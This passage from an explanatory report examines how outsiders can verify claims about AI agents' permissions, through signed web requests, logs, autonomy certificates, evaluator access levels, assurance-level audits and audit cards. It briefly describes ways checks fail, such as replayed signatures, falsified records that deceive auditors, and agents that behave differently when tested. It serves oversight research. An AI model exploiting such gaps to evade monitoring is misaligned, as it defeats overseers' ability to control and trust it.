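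If the record lists a browser logged in to a shop with a stored card, the supplier can reject the claim that the assistant cannot pay, even if every other field is empty. A listed safeguard can also be evidence of access. The Index lists ChatGPT Agent as needing approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, which implies that it can reach a checkout. The entry rules out the claim that the agent has no means of buying, but it doesn't show how often the agent buys things or whether the approval step works.

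The incomplete disclosures about internal agents can refute claims in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's statement that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Readers can't infer the agents' permissions from that figure, and people may still approve many of the changes. But the figure is enough to reject any claim that Claude cannot affect the software Anthropic uses to build its next models.

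## Can third parties check the records?

The employer could support its claims about the office assistant with a bank setting or an inspection of the browser, but the supplier would have to take the employer's word for both. An outsider's ability to check such claims depends mainly on access, so the table starts with the check that needs the least access.

| Check | Who can do it | What it can confirm | What it can refute |
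|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Anyone | That a developer makes a claim, and about which version | A claim that the developer's other documents contradict |
| Using the product | Any customer | That a tool or an approval prompt exists | "It always asks before buying" |
| Reading open code | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | Which actions the harness holds for approval | A described limit that the code lacks |
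| Observing traffic | Websites the agent visits | Which service sent a request | "It always identifies itself to websites" |
| Inspecting logs and settings | The operator and anyone it lets in | Which permissions applied on a given date | "An employee approved every order" |
| Auditing the company | Auditors the company admits | That staff follow the stated rules in the areas examined | Claims about internal agents |

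Most of these checks are better at refuting claims than confirming them. For example, a single unapproved purchase disproves the claim that an agent always asks before buying, but an agent that asked every time it was checked could still buy something without asking later.

### Documents, products and code

Comparing documents can expose contradictions, such as the two statements about memory in the Index's entry for ChatGPT Agent, but it cannot show whether a limit on an agent works.

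A customer can go further by asking an agent to buy something and seeing whether it stops for approval. If the purchase fails, though, the customer may not be able to tell whether the agent lacked the tool, the permission or the skill. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the model is capable of, and that usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials.

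Readers can answer some of these questions by inspecting open code. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index have a public harness, where a reader can look up the rule for which commands need approval. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a low-risk first step in assessing autonomy that takes few resources, but they note that it does not capture how the agent and its user interact. Inspecting the code also does not show which settings a particular customer has chosen, or whether a version that runs on the developer's servers uses the same code.

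### Signed web requests

A website that an agent visits can check which service sent the request, and the agent's customer cannot easily fake this. Older methods of checking are weak because anyone can copy the label that a browser or bot uses to identify itself, and many customers of a cloud platform may share its internet addresses.

HTTP Message Signatures, the standard known as RFC 9421, let a sender sign a web request cryptographically. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, adapt the standard to bots and agents. Their draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and people usually call the scheme Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

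1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software chooses which parts to sign. These must include the website's domain or the full address of the page, as well as the address where the provider publishes its keys. The software also records when the signature was created, when it expires and which key it used.
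3. The software signs these details with the private key and attaches three headers (lines of information that accompany a web request). They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the public keys.
4. The website fetches the keys from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and finds the right one.
5. The website checks the signature against the parts it covers. If they match and the signature has not expired, someone with a key published at that address must have signed them.

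The website then decides whether to let the agent in. Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likewise argues that knowing an agent's identity is not enough to decide whether to admit it. Signed A2A cards have the same limit.

A signature may not even tie an agent to a particular action. If it covers only the domain and the address of the keys, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let providers sign more of the request, such as the specific page. But the signature covers the body of the request, which often contains the details of an order, only if the agent adds a digest (a short code computed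 from the body) and signs that too. Without a signed digest, a shop that received a signed order for 500 boxes of paper might be unable to prove that the agent's software had signed for that quantity.

The person using the agent is also hard to identify. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites can see which service runs an agent but not who is using it. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls the result "transitive trust", because a website may trust the service without trusting all of its users. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' websites, is experimenting with passing on information about the user. If the office assistant ordered from the supplier's website through a signed browser, the supplier could confirm which service ran the browser, but not whether an employee had approved the order or whether the assistant was allowed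 to place it.

Third parties can also use web traffic to check how an agent behaves. Cloudflare counts a bot as "verified" only if it identifies itself honestly, keeps its request rate reasonable and obeys robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website bots should avoid. Cloudflare removes services that break its rules. This provides an outside check on claims about web conduct, although Cloudflare sells bot management and can only judge the traffic it sees.

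### Who signs requests now

Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the 2025 Index that signed its requests. Some services outside the Index did too, and several large companies have since started:

| Company | What it signs | Extent of signing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work | Every request |
| Google | Requests from Google-Agent | A subset, as an experiment |
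| Meta | Requests from its Muse agent and a web indexer | Few requests so far |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Requests from AgentCore Browser, which developers use to build agents | Optional |
| Cloudflare | Requests from its Browser Rendering service | Signing since Cloudflare launched Web Bot Auth |

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* also lists Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, along with ChatGPT agent, as the first outside services that Cloudflare classed as signed agents. AWS announced its Web Bot Auth feature in October 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)*, and its *BrowserSigningConfigInput* describes the setting that turns the feature on or off. Google published instructions for websites on May 4, 2026. Meta made no announcement, but *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company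 DataDome noticed the signatures, which began around October 12.

Many agents sign only some of their requests, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a request is fake. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well, because a genuine request from Google's agent may be unsigned.

A valid signature may also lead a website owner to the wrong record. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the security companies Akamai and HUMAN still list this browser as "ChatGPT Agent". Cloudflare lists it as "dots, OpenAI" in one menu and under "ChatGPT Operator" in another. An owner who looked up "ChatGPT Agent" in the Index would find a description of the product as it was at the end of 2025.

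### Logs and settings

For a single deployment, the best evidence is usually in the operator's settings and logs. An inspector could check the office assistant's configuration to see which accounts it uses and which actions the harness holds for approval. The inspector could then compare last month's orders with the approvals in the log. One order without a matching approval would refute the claim that an employee approves every purchase.

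The list of orders should come from the shop or the bank, because the employer controls the assistant's log and could have left orders out. Many employers may not have a log, given how few developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they kept one. Even a complete log would show only that someone clicked "approve", not whether they read the order first.

Outsiders usually get this kind of access only after something goes wrong, as when METR investigated the July 2026 incident. The supplier could ask for it in advance, for instance by accepting orders from the assistant only if the assistant's settings are inspected every year.

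### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body check an agent's autonomy before other people rely on the agent. The body would issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level, from L1 to L5, at which the agent can operate. The certificate would apply only to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it along with the rest of the agent's published information.

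The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a safety case adapted to show that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the results supported the case, it would grant the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask the developer to revise the agent or the case.

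A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, Feng and colleagues write that a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent may need approval. The developer would then have to repeat the certification process, although the issuer could speed it up for minor updates.

One objection is that nobody has a good test for an agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues call the evaluation of autonomy a missing piece. Their suggested method finds the least help an agent needs to succeed at a task, but a certificate has to establish the most autonomy the agent will exercise. An agent that consulted its user in every private test might still fail to do so on an unusual task. They compare the certificates to those that Cloudflare offers websites, but software can check a website's configuration automatically, while checking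 an agent's behaviour takes many trials and some judgement. If the harness enforced the consultation, the issuer could be much more confident because it could inspect the code.

Frequent updates are another problem. Claude Code can change several times in two weeks, and someone would have to decide which updates were minor. A one-line change to the default approval setting might move most users to a different autonomy level. Users can also add tools themselves. If an employee connected the accounting system to the office assistant, the certificate might lapse without the developer or issuer knowing.

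A product that can run at any level from L1 to L4 would need an L4 certificate, even if the employer had chosen a lower setting. The scheme seems most practical for agents with a fixed set of tools and approval rules that the harness enforces. Even then, a reader would need the list of tools as well as the level.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Evaluators who test a model before its release usually work under an agreement with the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe these arrangements by the evaluators' access to the model, the information they receive and the time they have. They combine the three into access levels:

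| Level | Access to the model | Information about the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read outputs, including from versions without refusal training | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools, permissions and scaffolds |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data and fine-tune the model | Non-public MCP settings for tools, data and applications, plus settings for generating outputs |
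| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal workings | Design of the agent's scaffolding, including how it filters outside information |

Each level includes everything in the one before. The evaluation time is at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so deeper access to the model mainly helps evaluators check inability claims. An evaluator with white-box access might uncover an ability that ordinary prompting misses. The last column matters more for claims about missing access, because an evaluator might learn from the MCP settings whether a model's email account is read-only, but could not learn this from the model's internal workings. At AL2, an evaluator could compare those settings with a public list of tools and find a connector that the list omits.

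Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot verify what developers tell them. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, for example, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This was more useful than no statement, but METR had to trust OpenAI. The deployed agent may also differ from the tested one, because a developer can change the model in the weeks before release.

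Evaluators have often had much less access than these levels describe. In 2025, they had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model. But they considered AL2 "clearly within reach" in January 2026, because developers could limit the security risks with existing methods.

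### AI Assurance Levels

An evaluation of one model can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine a well-controlled public product and miss an internal tool with broader permissions. Agent records can mislead in the same way. Both audits and agent records can also go out of date when the company adds a tool, relaxes a filter or changes the system prompt, even if the model stays the same.

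Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, including their internal deployments, computing hardware and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Here is roughly what each level could establish about a deployment:

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor could establish | What the auditor could miss |
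|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The tested system has no glaring failures in its safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | The tested system is the one in use, and staff follow the rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The limits hold across the company and continue to hold after changes | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
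| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The limits hold even if the company tries to deceive the auditor | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company claims that its internal coding agents cannot start a large training run without approval. An AAL-1 auditor would mostly have to accept the company's statement. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview staff, read samples of the training logs and compare them with records of how the company allocated its computing power. An AAL-3 auditor could monitor computing use continuously and notice an unapproved run. If the company might have falsified its records, the auditor would need the hardware checks and tamper-evident logs of AAL-4.

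Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they said AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were unsure about both. Their cost figures are also rough estimates.

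They would match the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year and examine each major release or incident as it happens, while software monitors configuration changes. Auditors would list the assumptions behind their findings, and a finding would lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stopped being true. Under this rule, the Index's outdated entry for Claude Code would have lapsed.

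The scheme covers frontier developers, so even a perfect audit of the company that made the office assistant's model would not show which logins the employer had saved. Spending $300,000 to audit an assistant that orders stationery would not make sense either. An ordinary IT auditor could probably answer most of the supplier's questions after a day with the assistant's settings and logs.

### Audit cards

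A reader also needs to know what access an auditor had. The Index's entry for ChatGPT Agent lists SecureBio as an outside tester of biological risks but does not give the test conditions, so a reader could easily mistake the tests for an inspection of the whole product.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for such information, which developers could also include in a system card. It covers six features of an audit:

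- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background.
- **What:** whether they tested a model or a whole system, for what purpose, and which changes would make the results obsolete.
- **How:** the procedure, and why the test is relevant to the claim.
- **Access:** which version they could examine, with or without safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** how the auditors were chosen and who paid them.
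- **Review:** who checked the work, and how readers can report errors.

For each feature, the card should also justify the auditors' choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

*Audit Cards* also scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they covered these features, with 2 points for a thorough account of a feature, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average score was 1.25 for what was tested but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and none gave a thorough account. Only three gave any information about how the auditors were chosen or paid.

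These scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not the quality of the tests, and many of the reports came from developers that had evaluated their own models. Newer reports may be better. Still, the gaps were in the information readers most need to judge an auditor's independence. For an agent, the access entry should list the tools, accounts and permissions active during the test, since "API access" could describe a model with no tools or one with a terminal.

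### Publication or confidential audit

Developers could avoid some of these problems by publishing everything an auditor would see. Anyone could then check the record, including competitors and security researchers who have no contract with the developer and no reason to soften their findings. Brave, for example, found a weakness in Perplexity's Comet without being Perplexity's auditor. Public details also let readers compare agents and catch contradictions like those in the Index.

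But a full account of an agent's filters, network rules and scaffolding would help attackers get around them, and competitors could copy the design. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of these details should therefore stay confidential, and that many also need expert interpretation. They propose that auditors examine the evidence privately and publish their conclusions. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

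This protects secrets, but the reader has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. An auditor that depends on the developer for future work may be reluctant to publish bad news. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also recommend finding ways to pay auditors that don't go through the company being audited. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion. These safeguards are sensible, but several contributors to the proposal work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies commissioned audits.

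Confidential access also carries some risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally pass one company's methods to another. They suggest temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and nondisclosure agreements, all of which other industries use. Technical methods could let an auditor run tests without seeing the secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such method, but only on small systems that were not in production.

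Publishing and private auditing work best for different facts. Suppliers learn a lot from a public record that the office assistant needs approval to message new recipients, and the record is of very little use to an attacker. The exact list of approved recipients is more sensitive, and an auditor can check it privately. Developers could divide their records the same way, publishing an agent's tools, its default permissions and the conditions of each test, and leaving the filter thresholds and network configuration to auditors.

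Publishing the claims also makes the confidential audit more useful. If the developer has published the claim "the terminal can only download files", the auditor has something specific to test, and any customer who sees the terminal upload a file can report that the claim is false. If the audit's only published result is "no significant problems found", outsiders have nothing to compare with the agent's behaviour.

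### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, has the most detailed rules on evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues report that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate. Signatories must also give evaluation teams the system prompt, the training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk and the method. For monitoring after release, they must let outside evaluators use the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and read the model's reasoning.

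The Code does not define "appropriate" access precisely. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum, and they include an agent's tools and permissions at that level. That reading is reasonable, because evaluators can hardly judge a safeguard without knowing what the agent can reach, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. A developer might argue that the system prompt and black-box access are enough. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access, including to source code.

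California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, relies more on disclosure. When large frontier developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire an outside evaluator or to list an agent's tools and permissions. Only the state sees the summaries that cover developers' internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can sue developers for violations, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

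Both the Code and SB 53 apply to the companies that develop models. Neither requires an employer that builds an office assistant on someone else's model to publish the assistant's permissions or let anyone inspect them. The supplier would have to negotiate the right to inspect them in its contract with the employer.
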